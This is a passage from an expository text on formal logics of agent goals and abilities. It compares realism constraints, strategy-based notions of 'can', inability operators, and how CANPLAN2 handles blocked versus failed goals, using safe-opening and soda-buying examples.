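- A possible path: the safe opens on at least one path that the agent still considers open to it.
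- A strategy: there is a way for the agent to act that would get the safe open, whatever anyone else does.
- A known strategy: the agent knows, of one particular strategy, that it would work.
- A relevant plan: the agent's plan library contains a plan for opening the safe.

Leaving the plan library aside for a moment, each of these is more demanding than the one before it:

| Situation | Consistent? | Possible path? | Strategy? | Known strategy? |
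|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows that the door is welded shut for good | yes | no | no | no |
| The agent knows the code, but a guard must also turn a key and may refuse | yes | yes | no | no |
| The agent does not know the code, and the safe locks for good after three wrong tries | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The agent knows the code, and nothing else is needed | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the third case, a strategy exists, which is to dial the right code. The safe's owner could identify it, but the agent can't tell it from the 99 others.

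The order holds only if the agent's beliefs are true. An agent that wrongly believes the door is welded shut may have a strategy for opening it but believe there is no possible path on which it does so.

A relevant plan has no fixed place in this order. An agent may have the code in its belief base but no rule in its library for the event openSafe. An AgentSpeak interpreter does not work out new plans from facts, so the agent does nothing. Conversely, the library may contain the rule

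openSafe : AtSafe ← dial(17) ; pull

although the owner has since changed the code or welded the door. The plan is still relevant, because its event matches, and the interpreter doesn't check whether it would work. Winikoff and colleagues hoped that requiring a plan for every goal would help to exclude goals such as stopping the rain. It does, unless a programmer writes a plan for a rain dance.

### Known inevitable and known impossible

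Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, give a precise account of what an agent knows about its possible paths. They use the situation calculus, a logical language for describing situations and the actions that lead from one to the next. Their paths are infinite, and each step on a path is an action that is executable at that point. K(s′, s) means that an agent in situation s thinks it could be in situation s′. For a condition φ on paths, they define:

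- KInevitable(φ, s): φ holds on every path that starts in any situation s′ with K(s′, s).
- KImpossible(φ, s): KInevitable(¬φ, s).

An agent knows that φ is inevitable if φ comes out true however events unfold from every situation it considers possible, and knows that φ is impossible if φ comes out false in all those cases. For most goals, it knows neither. If the agent knows only that the safe's code has two digits, it considers 100 situations possible, one for each code. From each situation, some paths lead to an open safe, and on others the agent walks away without opening it.

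When deciding whether a goal is achievable, Khan and Lespérance consider only executable paths from situations that fit what the agent knows. The monitors in the previous section don't have this restriction. An agent can therefore know that ◇soda is impossible once it knows that the factory is bankrupt and the last can is gone.

Anything an agent knows to be impossible in this sense is impossible, because the actual situation is always among those the agent considers possible. But a goal can be impossible without the agent knowing it, for example if someone welded the safe shut before the agent arrived. The test "not known to be impossible" is therefore easy to pass, and more goals pass it when the agent knows less.

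A typical agent program can't examine all these paths. In CAN, the programmer has to anticipate the signs that a goal is impossible and write them into the goal's failure condition.

### What an agent must believe about its goals

It seems irrational to pursue something one believes to be impossible. The logics rule this out with realism constraints, which link the worlds an agent wants to the worlds it considers possible. Here are three such constraints, as Meyer and colleagues describe them:

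| | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | every goal world is a belief world | BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ) |
| Sadek | at least one goal world is a belief world | BEL(φ) → ¬GOAL(¬φ) |
| Rao and Georgeff | every belief world has a cut-down version among the goal worlds | GOAL(α) → BEL(α), if α is about options |

Suppose an agent believes that it will never open the safe. Under Cohen and Levesque's constraint, never opening the safe is then one of its goals. Since its goals are consistent, opening the safe can't also be one. The constraint thus excludes goals the agent believes it will never achieve. But as in the earlier sunrise example, it also makes whatever the agent believes inevitable a goal, including its own failure.

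Khan and Lespérance accept this price. In their framework an agent chooses among its stored goals by priority, and they prove two theorems about the chosen ones:

- KInevitable(φ) → CGoal(φ)
- CGoal(φ) → ¬KImpossible(φ)

CGoal(φ) means that φ is a chosen goal. One reply to critics of realism is that an inevitable φ is a chosen goal only in the sense that it is true in the worlds the agent means to bring about, and that the agent does not actively pursue it. A goal the agent does pursue is called a primary chosen goal, and it must come from a single stored goal. An agent can know that something is inevitable without having it as a primary chosen goal.

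Sadek excludes hopeless goals without turning everything the agent believes inevitable into a goal. The requirement is only that at least one world be both a goal world and a belief world. If the agent believes that the safe will never open, it stays shut in the shared world, so opening it is not true in all goal worlds and is not a goal. But the safe may open in other goal worlds, in which case its staying shut isn't a goal either. Under this requirement, agents no longer choose only among futures they think could happen.

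Rao and Georgeff's constraint runs from goals to beliefs, the opposite direction to Cohen and Levesque's, although both are called "strong realism". If an agent has the goal optional(◇open), it must believe optional(◇open), that is, believe that the safe opens on some path. For every world w that the agent considers possible, there is a goal world that is w with some of its branches removed. The safe opens on some path in that goal world, and the same path exists in w, so optional(◇open) is true in w. Because this holds for every such w, the agent believes optional(◇open).

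The argument fails for inevitable(◇open), because w may have further paths on which the safe stays shut. Rao and Georgeff therefore restrict the rule to formulas in which "inevitable" appears, if at all, only under negation or inside a belief, goal or intention. This allows an agent to aim for a future in which success is inevitable without believing that it is inevitable.

This constraint also has a drawback, because it rules out any goal that the agent thinks may be impossible. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether the door is welded shut, so it considers two worlds possible, one where the safe can open and one where it can't. Some goal world must be a cut-down version of the second, and the safe opens on no path there, so opening the safe is not a goal. But people often pursue goals like this, such as finding a lost ring that may have gone down the drain. Cohen and Levesque's agents can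 do so too, because they need only a single world in which the ring turns up.

### Opportunity plus ability

The KARO framework makes achievability part of what it is to have a goal. Its name stands for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. Meyer and colleagues start from two facts about an action α:

- A(α): the agent has the ability to do α. A model simply lists the actions of which the agent is capable.
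- O(α): the agent has the opportunity to do α, because there is at least one state to which α leads from here.

A robot with a good arm has the ability to turn a dial, but it has no opportunity while the safe is in another room. A robot without an arm may stand in front of the safe and have the opportunity but not the ability. Writing ⟨α⟩φ for "φ holds in at least one state to which α leads", KARO combines these facts:

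- Practical possibility: P(α, φ) = A(α) ∧ O(α) ∧ ⟨α⟩φ.
- Can: Can(α, φ) = K P(α, φ), where K means "the agent knows that".
- Realisability: φ is realisable if there is a finite sequence of basic actions a₁; …; aₙ for which P(a₁; …; aₙ, φ) is true.
- Goal: φ is a goal if the agent desires φ, φ is false, and φ is realisable.

Meyer and colleagues present this definition of a goal as a simplification and note that one might also require the agent to have selected φ from among its desires. A goal would then be an unfulfilled wish that the agent has chosen and could implement.

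KARO counts a chosen wish as a goal only if it is unfulfilled and implementable, and both conditions depend on the state of the world rather than on the agent's attitudes. GOAL has one similar condition, but it depends on the agent's beliefs, since an agent can't have as a goal something it already believes to be true. In KARO, if someone welds a safe shut overnight, a robot that still wants it open and still expects to open it has lost the goal without noticing. An agent in KARO also can't have an impossible goal, only an impossible wish, because goals are implementable by definition.

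An agent's knowledge matters when it forms an intention. An agent has a possible intention to do α with result φ if Can(α, φ) is true and it knows that φ is one of its goals. Suppose the code to a safe is 42 and the agent doesn't know it. Opening the safe is realisable, because dialling 42 would open it, so it can be a goal. The agent also knows that opening the safe is realisable, since some code must work. But Can(dial 42, open) is false because the agent doesn't know that 42 is the code, so it can't intend to open the safe by dialling 42.

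Belkaid and Sabouret (2014), in *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents*, use a definition of the same type for a character in practice job interviews. A desire is one of the character's goals if it is strong enough, does not conflict with a stronger desire, and is believed by the character to be achievable. Belkaid and Sabouret express the last condition as a belief, held to some degree, that the desired state will come about. The degree is the proportion of the agent's belief worlds in which this happens. But the formula sets no minimum degree, so taken literally, it would allow even a desire that is fulfilled in none of those worlds.

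### What an agent can do but never will

Practical possibility concerns one agent and its actions. When other agents are acting too, a desired result may depend on what they do, and one has to ask whether the agent has a strategy that copes with them. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an early definition. They describe the world as a system of connected automata, simple machines that change state in response to signals from one another. To find out what an automaton p can do, they cut its output lines and feed in signals from outside instead. Then

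can(p, π, s) is true if some sequence of signals on p's output lines would eventually bring the system from situation s into a state that satisfies π.

In one example, automaton 2 keeps a running total that starts at 0. Automaton 1 sends it a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, so the total is 2, then 3, then 4, and never 1. If we cut the line from automaton 1 and send a 1 at the first step instead, the total becomes 1. So automaton 1 can bring the total to 1, although it never will. Automaton 3 can't, because its signals can only add to the total, which automaton 1 has already raised to 2 after one step.

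Even in a deterministic system, what a part can do is clearly different from what it does. McCarthy and Hayes argue that a program choosing its next action needs a notion of what it can do, because it has not yet worked out what it will do.

Whether a person can achieve a goal depends on where we draw the boundary between the person and the world. If we draw it at the joints, the person can run at top speed for an hour, since some sequence of joint movements amounts to that. If we draw it at the nerves that control the muscles, the muscles' limits count, so the person can't sprint for an hour but can still ride a unicycle without having learnt. If we draw it at an imagined "organ of will", which makes decisions and leaves the brain to carry them out with the knowledge it has, the person can't dial the President's secret telephone number, but could dial that number if someone read it out.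 McCarthy and Hayes conclude that no single notion of "can" is best, and that people sometimes use two in one sentence.

A definition of achievability must also account for signals from outside the system. It can require a fixed sequence of outputs that achieves the goal whatever signals arrive, or it can allow the outputs to depend on the signals. For example, a safe might display a new random code each minute and open when someone dials that code. No fixed sequence is sure to open it, but copying the display always does, so opening the safe is achievable only under the second definition. McCarthy and Hayes did not know which definition to prefer.

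Later logics of strategy allow actions to depend on what has happened so far. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ means that the agents in group A have strategies that together guarantee that φ will eventually be true, whatever the other agents do. A strategy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. If the safe needs both a code and the guard's key, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩◇open is false and ⟨⟨agent, guard⟩⟩◇open is true. Rao and Georgeff's operators correspond to the extreme cases, since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ amounts to optional(◇φ) if A contains everyone whose choices affect the outcome, and to inevitable(◇φ) if A is empty.

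### Strategies an agent can follow

Basic ATL assumes that agents can see which state they are in. So even when an agent doesn't know the code to a safe, the rule "dial 00 if the code is 00, dial 01 if the code is 01", and so on, counts as a strategy. The agent knows that this rule opens the safe at the first attempt in every state, but can't follow it without knowing the code.

Logicians therefore require a strategy to be uniform, meaning that it assigns the same action to situations the agent cannot tell apart. To know how to reach the goal, the agent also needs one uniform strategy that works from every situation it considers possible. "Dial 42" is uniform, but it fails this second condition if the agent considers other codes possible, even when the code is in fact 42.

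An agent without the code knows that there is a strategy that will open the safe, but not which one. If an agent has the code, there is a particular strategy that it knows will work, so only this agent can open the safe. The two cases differ in whether "there is a strategy" comes after or before "the agent knows".

Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, points out that information reduces the number of possibilities but increases the number of strategies. An agent with one try at a safe with 100 possible codes, and no information about the right one, has 100 uniform strategies, one for each code it might dial. If it can see the code, it can choose any of 100 actions in each of 100 situations, which gives 100¹⁰⁰ strategies, one of which always opens the safe.

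**Unlimited tries.** If the safe allows any number of tries, the agent can dial 00, 01, 02 and so on until the door opens. This strategy is uniform because it depends only on which codes have failed, which the agent can observe. It opens the safe within 100 tries whatever the code is, so the agent knows how to open the safe before it knows the code.

The agent needs to remember its failures. Without memory, every situation in which the safe is shut looks the same to it, so a uniform strategy must choose the same code each time and works only if that code is right.

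If the safe locks permanently after three wrong tries, the agent sees only failures until it opens, so any uniform strategy amounts to a list of at most three codes. The best such list works in only 3 of the 100 situations. The agent therefore does not know how to open the safe, although there is a path to an open safe and a strategy for taking it.

Three wrong tries reduce the possible codes to 99, then 98, then 97. After the third, the safe is locked for good in every situation that the agent considers possible. Opening it is then known to be impossible in Khan and Lespérance's sense, even though the agent still doesn't know the code.

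If the code is written in a notebook on the desk, however, the strategy "read the notebook, then dial what it says" is uniform, because it begins the same way in all 100 situations and the reading makes them distinguishable. *Cognitive Robotics* (Levesque and Lakemeyer 2007) treats reading as a sensing action, which doesn't change the world but rules out every situation that disagrees with the result.

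In classical planning, as Levesque and Lakemeyer describe it, a program looks for a fixed sequence of actions that is certain to reach the goal given what the agent knows at the start. No fixed sequence is certain to open the safe with three tries, even with the notebook on the desk, because the agent doesn't yet know which code to dial. The agent needs a conditional plan, in which later actions depend on what it finds out.

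Alternatively, the agent can start acting and decide on later steps as information comes in. It then doesn't have to plan everything in advance, but its early steps may make the goal unachievable. An agent that starts guessing, and only thinks of the notebook after three wrong codes, has lost the ability to achieve its goal. Levesque and Lakemeyer describe a search operator that prevents such mistakes in the part of a program to which the programmer applies it. Before each step, the interpreter checks that it can still complete the rest of that part. The check takes time that a robot playing football, for example, doesn't have.

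### When actions can go wrong

So far each action has had one result in each situation, even if the agent did not know which. Some actions have several possible results. Levesque and Lakemeyer's example is a robot with a slippery gripper, whose attempts to pick up an object succeed with a probability of 0.95 and fail with a probability of 0.05. For such cases, researchers in automated planning distinguish three kinds of solution:

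- A weak solution reaches the goal if the actions turn out well. At least one possible run of the plan succeeds.
- A strong solution reaches the goal however the actions turn out, after a limited number of steps.
- A strong cyclic solution may have to repeat steps, but whatever happens, continuing with the plan can still lead to the goal.

A plan to try once to pick up a cup is a weak solution. A plan to keep trying until the robot holds the cup is a strong cyclic solution, provided that a failed attempt leaves the cup where it was. If each attempt fails with probability 0.05 and the attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row fail is 1 in 8,000. If a failed attempt may knock the cup off the table and break it, the plan to keep trying is only a weak solution.

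Dialling all the codes in order is a strong solution, since it succeeds within 100 tries. Retrying with the gripper is not, because no number of attempts guarantees that the robot will hold the cup. On the path where the gripper slips every time, ◇held is false, so under ATL the robot cannot guarantee success. Planners who accept strong cyclic solutions disregard such paths. They assume that if an action with several possible results is repeated forever in the same state, each result will eventually occur.

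KARO's practical possibility is weak because ⟨α⟩φ requires only that φ hold in at least one possible outcome of α. As Meyer and colleagues note, it is much stronger if actions are deterministic, since α then has only one possible outcome. If an agent's gripper is slippery, knowing that it "can" pick up the cup means knowing only that it might succeed.

### Is inability more than a lack of ability?

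Logicians have written a great deal about what agents can do and usually treat inability as its negation. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, gives inability its own operator. The basis is Marc Pauly's Coalition Logic, which describes the powers of coalitions, meaning any sets of agents, including the empty set ∅ and the set N of all agents. The formula ⟨C⟩φ means that coalition C has a joint action after which φ is true, whatever the other agents do at the same time. Unlike ATL, the logic looks only one step ahead. Wang adds the operator Iab, "is unable to ensure", with the definition

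Iab_C φ ↔ ¬⟨C⟩φ

So C is unable to ensure φ if, for each of its joint actions, the other agents have some action that makes φ false. Besides this definition and the usual rules of propositional logic, the system has four axioms and a rule that allows one to replace a formula with a provably equivalent one:

- ⟨C⟩⊤. Every coalition can ensure what is always true.
- ¬⟨C⟩⊥. No coalition can ensure a contradiction.
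- (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common. Separate coalitions can combine their powers.
- ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ → ⟨N⟩φ. Unless φ is bound to be false, all the agents together can make it true.

This system is not complete, although Wang states that it is both sound and complete. It lacks the axiom ⟨C⟩(φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨C⟩φ, under which anyone who can ensure two things together can ensure each of them. This axiom is true in all of Wang's models but does not follow from the listed axioms, because one can assign powers to two agents so that every listed axiom holds and agent 1 can ensure p ∧ q but not p. The omission is easy to repair and doesn't affect the laws of inability, which Wang proves directly from the models.

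Some of these laws hold in only one direction:

- If a coalition is unable to ensure φ, so is every smaller coalition within it. The reverse fails when two people each hold one of the two keys to a vault. Neither can open it alone, but together they can.
- If φ implies ψ, an agent that is unable to ensure ψ is unable to ensure φ. Being unable to ensure the more demanding φ says nothing about ψ.
- If an agent is unable to ensure φ, it is unable to ensure φ ∧ ψ. But at a fork in the road, an agent can go left and can go right, and is unable to do both.
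- If an agent is unable to ensure φ ∨ ψ, it is unable to ensure either. The reverse fails if a shopkeeper will hand over soda or water as the shopkeeper pleases. The agent can't ensure that it gets soda and can't ensure that it gets water, but it can ensure that it gets one or the other.

An agent may be unable to ensure a goal even when its opponents are unable to prevent it. Wang shows this with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin at the same time, and player 1 wins if the sides match. Player 1 cannot ensure a match and player 2 cannot prevent one, because neither knows which side the other will show.

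For the set of all agents, inability is equivalent to impossibility: Iab_N φ ↔ ⟨∅⟩¬φ. If all the agents acting together are unable to bring about φ, then φ will be false at the next step whatever they do. The logic can therefore distinguish a door that is welded shut, which nobody can open, from one that stays shut because the guard refuses to turn the key.

In the formalism, inability is just the negation of ability. Every formula with the inability operator Iab can be translated into one without it, and Wang proves that the operator adds no theorems about ability. Wang argues that a definable notion can still deserve its own study. Possibility is definable from necessity, and logicians treated ignorance as merely the absence of knowledge before they developed a theory of it. This is fair, but the laws Wang proves for inability are mostly laws of ability restated in terms of its negation,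 so they do not yet show that inability has a logic of its own.

In everyday use, "unable" often covers more than this operator does. An agent that doesn't know the code counts as able to open the safe, because dialling 42, an action available to it, would open it. Conversely, an agent that needs one step to dial and another to pull the handle counts as unable, because it can't open the safe in the next step, although ⟨agent⟩⟨agent⟩open is true because it can do so in two. Wang acknowledges both limits and lists lack of knowledge, lack of resources and change over time as subjects for further work. If inability ever becomes more than a negation, it will probably be because these cases behave differently. For example, an agent can learn a code by reading a notebook, but reading won't help it with a welded door.

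### Different kinds of "can"

Werner's essay, which adapts earlier work, distinguishes many of these cases by defining several kinds of ability. All of them require a strategy to exist, but they differ in where it has to come from and what it may rely on.

| Kind of ability | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| objective | some logically possible strategy leads to the result, whatever others do | the agent could dial 42, though it doesn't know the code |
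| subjective | the agent can construct such a strategy from its own repertoire | the agent knows the code |
| coordinative | the agent can construct a strategy that works, given what it knows of others' plans | the agent knows the code, and knows that the guard will turn the key at noon |
| cooperative | the members of a group have strategies that work in combination | the agent and the guard agree to open the safe together |
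| probabilistic | a strategy leads to the result with probability p | the agent has three guesses, so p is 3 per cent |

Werner illustrates the difference between objective and subjective ability with a game of chess. Boris, an average player, has a winning strategy against Bobby, meaning that some sequence of replies would win. Bobby, a grandmaster, can see this strategy but Boris can't, so Boris is objectively able to win but subjectively unable to.

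Subjective ability resembles having a relevant plan, since Werner describes the agent's repertoire as a library from which it builds strategies. But a strategy counts only if it leads to the result, whereas a plan in an AgentSpeak library counts as relevant even if it would fail, for example because it dials an old code. Subjective ability also falls slightly short of knowing how. Werner admits that the definition does not distinguish an agent that realises it has a working strategy in its repertoire from one that has such a strategy without realising it.

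Coordinative ability lets an agent plan for a goal that would otherwise be merely possible, by using its information about other agents' plans. If the agent doesn't know whether the guard will come, it has no strategy for opening the safe. Once it has information that the guard will turn the key at noon, it has a strategy, even though the guard hasn't agreed to help. Because the definition relies on the agent's information, the agent still counts as able to open the safe if that information is wrong and the guard is on holiday, even though it won't be able to open it at noon.

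Werner also attaches costs and benefits to abilities. If a locksmith would open the safe for between 100 and 300 euros, the agent can open it at a cost of 300 on the pessimistic definition and 100 on the optimistic one. A third definition uses the average cost, weighted by probability. Werner sets no minimum probability and no maximum cost, so the agent's designer has to decide whether a 3 per cent chance makes a goal achievable. The agent may as well try three codes if a wrong guess has no penalty, but it would do better to look for the notebook first if the third wrong guess destroys the contents of the safe.

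## When is a goal blocked, and how does that differ from being impossible?

An agent's current plan is blocked when no transition rule gives it a next step. Checking for this takes much less work than establishing that the goal is impossible, which would require the agent to consider every path still open to it. Sardina and Padgham build their language CANPLAN2 around the check for blocked plans, which determines when an agent gives up one way of reaching a goal and tries another.

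### Choosing a plan and falling back

The rules need a little more notation:

- Δ = {ψ₁ : P₁, …, ψₙ : Pₙ} is a set of plans with their context conditions. As a program, it means "run one of these plans whose condition holds".
- P₁ ▷ P₂ means "run P₁ and keep P₂ in reserve".
- ⟨B, P⟩ ↛ means that no rule gives P a next step when the agent's beliefs are B.

When the agent has to respond to an event e, it first collects the relevant plans, which are those whose event matches. It then selects an applicable plan, one whose condition also follows from its beliefs:

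```
  Collect:    Δ = {ψ : P | the library contains e : ψ ← P}
              --------------------------------------------
                         ⟨B, !e⟩ → ⟨B, Δ⟩

  Select:           ψ : P is in Δ        B ⊨ ψ
              --------------------------------------------
                 ⟨B, Δ⟩ → ⟨B, P ▷ (Δ without ψ : P)⟩
```

The plans the agent did not select stay in reserve while P runs. If P finishes, the agent discards them. If P gets stuck, the agent can fall back on them:

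```
  Fall back:   P₁ ≠ nil     ⟨B, P₁⟩ ↛     ⟨B, P₂⟩ → ⟨B′, P₂′⟩
               ----------------------------------------------
                         ⟨B, P₁ ▷ P₂⟩ → ⟨B′, P₂′⟩
```

The last premise is new in CANPLAN2. In its predecessor, CANPLAN, an agent could drop a stuck plan and only then find that no alternative could run. A CANPLAN2 agent drops the plan only if an alternative can take a step immediately. Otherwise it keeps the plan and waits.

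Two more rules apply to declarative goals:

```
  Start:           B ⊭ s ∨ f        ⟨B, !e⟩ → ⟨B, Δ⟩
              --------------------------------------------
              ⟨B, Goal(s, !e, f)⟩ → ⟨B, Goal(s, Δ ▷ Δ, f)⟩

  Restart:       B ⊭ s ∨ f        P ≠ Δ        ⟨B, P⟩ ↛
              ------------------------------------------------
              ⟨B, Goal(s, P ▷ Δ, f)⟩ → ⟨B, Goal(s, Δ ▷ Δ, f)⟩
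```

When an agent starts a goal, it makes two copies of the goal's relevant plans. The agent works with the left copy, which changes as the agent selects a plan and carries it out. The right copy never changes, so a restart can bring back the full set. An event goal, written !e, has no unchanged copy, and each selection removes a plan from its reserve, so the agent tries each plan at most once.

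The current strategy of a goal is the part to the left of ▷. For both !e and Goal(s, !e, f), Sardina and Padgham define the current strategy P as blocked if ⟨B, P⟩ ↛, meaning that it has no next step. For a declarative goal, this includes a plan that has finished without making s true, because a finished plan is nil, which has no next step. The cat that completes its climb and finds an empty table therefore has a blocked strategy, even though no step of the climb failed.

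A goal isn't necessarily blocked when its strategy is, because the agent may still be able to restart the goal. After a restart, the strategy is Δ itself, so the premise P ≠ Δ rules out a second restart. If no plan in Δ is applicable at that point, the goal is blocked.

### The empty shelf in three languages

The thirsty agent's plan library could contain these rules:

- quench : ⊤ ← Goal(HasSoda, !getSoda, Discontinued) ; drink
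- quench : WaterInShop ← takeWater ; drink
- getSoda : SodaInShop ← goToShop ; takeSoda

At home, the agent believes SodaInShop and has no belief about water. The action takeSoda has the precondition SodaInShop. When the agent reaches the shop, its sensors delete SodaInShop from the belief base and add WaterInShop.

AgentSpeak has no Goal construct, so the first rule contains !getSoda instead. The agent's intention is a stack, with the plan for getSoda on top of the plan for quench. At the shelf, the agent can't carry out takeSoda, so the stack has no next step. AgentSpeak allows the agent to drop the whole stack, including the goal of quenching its thirst. The agent would then still be thirsty but have no reason to pick up the water next to it.

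*Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010) describes the same behaviour in an earlier formal semantics, where an agent with no applicable plan for a subgoal discarded the whole intention. In Jason, such an agent instead creates a goal-deletion event, written −!getSoda. The programmer can write a plan for this event that reverses what the agent has done so far and then tries the goal again. Without such a plan, Jason drops the whole intention, so the agent never retries a goal unless it is programmed to. The plan patterns of Hübner and colleagues, which give AgentSpeak declarative goals, depend on this mechanism.

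**CAN.** In the rules that Winikoff and colleagues give for CAN, failing is itself a step. A test whose condition doesn't follow from B turns into the program "fail", and so does a set of plans with none applicable. Since these rules also assume that every action succeeds, the CAN version of the getSoda plan has to test for soda before the agent reaches for a can. At the empty shelf, this test fails, and the interpreter restarts the goal because the agent believes neither HasSoda nor Discontinued. From then on, it repeats three steps:

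1. !getSoda becomes the set of relevant plans.
2. No plan in the set is applicable, so the set becomes "fail".
3. The goal restarts with !getSoda.

An observer would see the agent standing in the shop, waiting for a delivery, but its program keeps running and the soda goal never fails. The interpreter tries the backup water plan only after a failure, so the agent ignores the water for as long as it waits.

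For CANPLAN2, let S be the set {SodaInShop : goToShop ; takeSoda}, W be the set {WaterInShop : takeWater ; drink}, and D be the failure condition Discontinued.

| Step | Rule | What remains to run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | collect | {⊤ : Goal(HasSoda, !getSoda, D) ; drink, WaterInShop : takeWater ; drink} |
| 2 | select | (Goal(HasSoda, !getSoda, D) ; drink) ▷ W |
| 3 | start | (Goal(HasSoda, S ▷ S, D) ; drink) ▷ W |
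| 4 | select | (Goal(HasSoda, (goToShop ; takeSoda ▷ ∅) ▷ S, D) ; drink) ▷ W |
| 5 | action | (Goal(HasSoda, (takeSoda ▷ ∅) ▷ S, D) ; drink) ▷ W |
| 6 | restart | (Goal(HasSoda, S ▷ S, D) ; drink) ▷ W |
| 7 | fall back | takeWater ; drink ▷ ∅ |

After step 5, the agent is in the shop and knows the soda is gone. It can't take any soda, and the reserve for getSoda is empty, so the strategy is blocked and the goal restarts. This time the only plan in S isn't applicable, and the goal can't restart again. The program on the left of W therefore has no next step, but W has one because the agent now believes there is water. The agent falls back on W, which removes the soda goal and leaves a plan for water.

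CAN and CANPLAN2 handle the goal in much the same way until the restart. The CAN agent then keeps restarting forever, whereas in CANPLAN2 the soda goal halts, which lets the water plan run.

### Why blocking starts at the bottom

In this run, the agent has the soda goal only because of its thirst. A program may contain longer chains of this kind, in which each goal serves the one above it. Sardina and Padgham's Theorem 2 describes what a block in such a chain implies. If the current strategy of a goal G is blocked, then at least one of the following is true of every goal below G in the chain:

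- its current strategy is blocked and it has no applicable alternative;
- it belongs to a planning goal, at G's level or lower, whose strategy is blocked.

The proof, which leaves planning goals aside for now, uses the fact that a step by a subgoal is also a step by the program that contains it. This follows from the rule for sequences and similar rules for the other constructs. So if some goal below G could take a step, G's strategy could too, and it wouldn't be blocked. G's strategy also isn't blocked if the lower goal is stuck but has an applicable alternative, since the agent can fall back on that alternative or restart the goal.

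Suppose the shop has soda after all but the agent has no cash, so it adopts the subgoal of getting some. The nearest cash machine is out of order. As long as the agent has another applicable plan for getting cash, its soda goal isn't blocked, and it won't fall back on water. Sardina and Padgham favor trying the subgoal's other plans first because this preserves as much as possible of what the agent has already done, which here includes walking to the shop. But the rules don't compare how much time, effort or money the options take. If the other plan for getting cash is a two-hour walk to the bank, the agent sets off for the bank, even if the shop is giving away water.

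The converse of the theorem is false, as the run at the empty shelf shows. After step 5, the strategy for getting soda is blocked and has no applicable alternative, but the strategy for quenching the agent's thirst isn't blocked yet, because the restart still counts as a step. The converse also fails when the agent pursues two subgoals of a goal in parallel. If one gets stuck, the agent can keep working on the other, so the goal above them isn't blocked.

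A planning goal, written Plan(P), needs its own clause because it may be unable to continue even when a goal inside it could take a step. The agent takes a step of P only if the interpreter can find a complete run of P that starts with that step. For example, the agent might be able to walk to the shop but have no way to complete the purchase there. However, the clause doesn't quite fit the rest of CANPLAN2, because another rule turns a planning goal without a solution into ?false, a test that can never succeed. Since this counts as a step, a planning goal is never blocked in the sense of the definition, and the program gets stuck one step later, at ?false.

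### Blocked, failed or suspended

The agent standing at the empty shelf is blocked, but it doesn't believe the failure condition for its soda goal, which is that the manufacturer has discontinued soda. It believes only that this shop has none. An agent that hears on its way to the shop that soda has been discontinued believes the failure condition but isn't blocked, because it can keep walking.

In CANPLAN2, a goal whose failure condition follows from B turns into ?false. Like the blocked soda goal, ?false has no next step, so the agent can fall back on water. But a blocked goal may be able to continue once the agent's beliefs change, whereas ?false can never run, because "false" doesn't follow from any consistent belief base.

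Suppose the shop has no water either. The soda goal is blocked, W has no applicable plan, and the agent waits. When no intention can move in a cycle, a CANPLAN2 rule still lets the agent take in outside events and update its beliefs and goals. If the sensors report on Thursday that soda has arrived, the plan for getSoda becomes applicable and the agent can select it. If water arrives first, the agent falls back on the water plan. If both arrive in the same cycle, the agent takes the soda, because it can fall back only while the soda goal is blocked.

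In the formal model of the environment, Thursday's delivery can arrive only if the agent is still acting on another intention. Sardina and Padgham define an environment as a function that takes the sequence of actions the agent has performed so far and returns a set of events. While every intention is stuck, the agent performs no actions, so the sequence and the returned events stay the same. One could fix this by counting waiting as an action or by giving the environment a state of its own, a variant that Sardina and Padgham mention.

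Whether an agent waits also depends on how the programmer wrote the goal, because CANPLAN2 removes a stuck intention if it contains no active declarative goal. With a plain !getSoda in the first rule, the agent would give up on quenching its thirst when it found the shelf empty and there was no water, just as in AgentSpeak. An agent that is already waiting in the shop also drops the whole intention if it learns that soda has been discontinued, because its only declarative goal turns into ?false. It does so even though water might arrive on Thursday. To make the agent keep waiting for water, the programmer has to make quenching the thirst a declarative goal too.

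By contrast, an agent may be able to work on a goal it has suspended. The museum robot, for example, could remove the paper cup but leaves it until morning. If the robot goes to remove the cup during the day and finds it behind a locked door, its goal is active but blocked. CANPLAN2 can't represent this difference because it has no suspended goals. Sardina and Padgham list this as a limitation, noting that an agent should sometimes suspend an intention until a test becomes true, whereas in CANPLAN2 an unmet test can only block the plan.

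The table compares these cases with impossibility.

| Situation | Blocked? | Failure condition believed? | Suspended? | Impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf is empty, and a delivery is due on Thursday | yes | no | no | no |
| The shelf is empty, and no soda is left anywhere, but the agent hasn't heard | yes | no | no | yes |
| The agent hears this news while walking to the shop | no | yes | no | yes |
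| The agent puts off buying soda until its battery is full | no | no | yes | no |

The agent can't tell the first two cases apart from its own beliefs.

Because the rules test preconditions against the belief base, an agent can also be wrong about what it can do. Suppose another customer has taken the last can, but the agent still believes it is there. The rule for actions then allows takeSoda and adds its effects to the belief base, so the agent believes it has soda until its sensors correct the mistake. In Jason, by contrast, the agent suspends an intention while it carries out an action, and the parts that move the robot report whether the action worked. Bordini and Hübner give the example of a robot that tries to move when something is in its way, which Jason treats as a failed action. A CANPLAN2 agent would have a blocked plan only if it already believed the way was not clear.

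### Discarding a stuck plan

In the abstract architecture of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, an agent never waits with a stuck plan. Each goal is either active or suspended and stores its current plan π, which may be the empty plan ε. If an active goal has a plan with no next step, the agent can discard the plan:

```
          π ≠ ε          ⟨B, π⟩ ↛
  --------------------------------------
  active goal with π → active goal with ε
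```

A planning function then supplies a new plan for an active goal whose plan is empty, unless the agent has a reason to drop or suspend the goal. As in CANPLAN2, the agent keeps the goal when its plan fails. If the agent at the empty shelf has the goal of quenching its thirst, it discards its plan to take soda, and the function may return a plan to take water.

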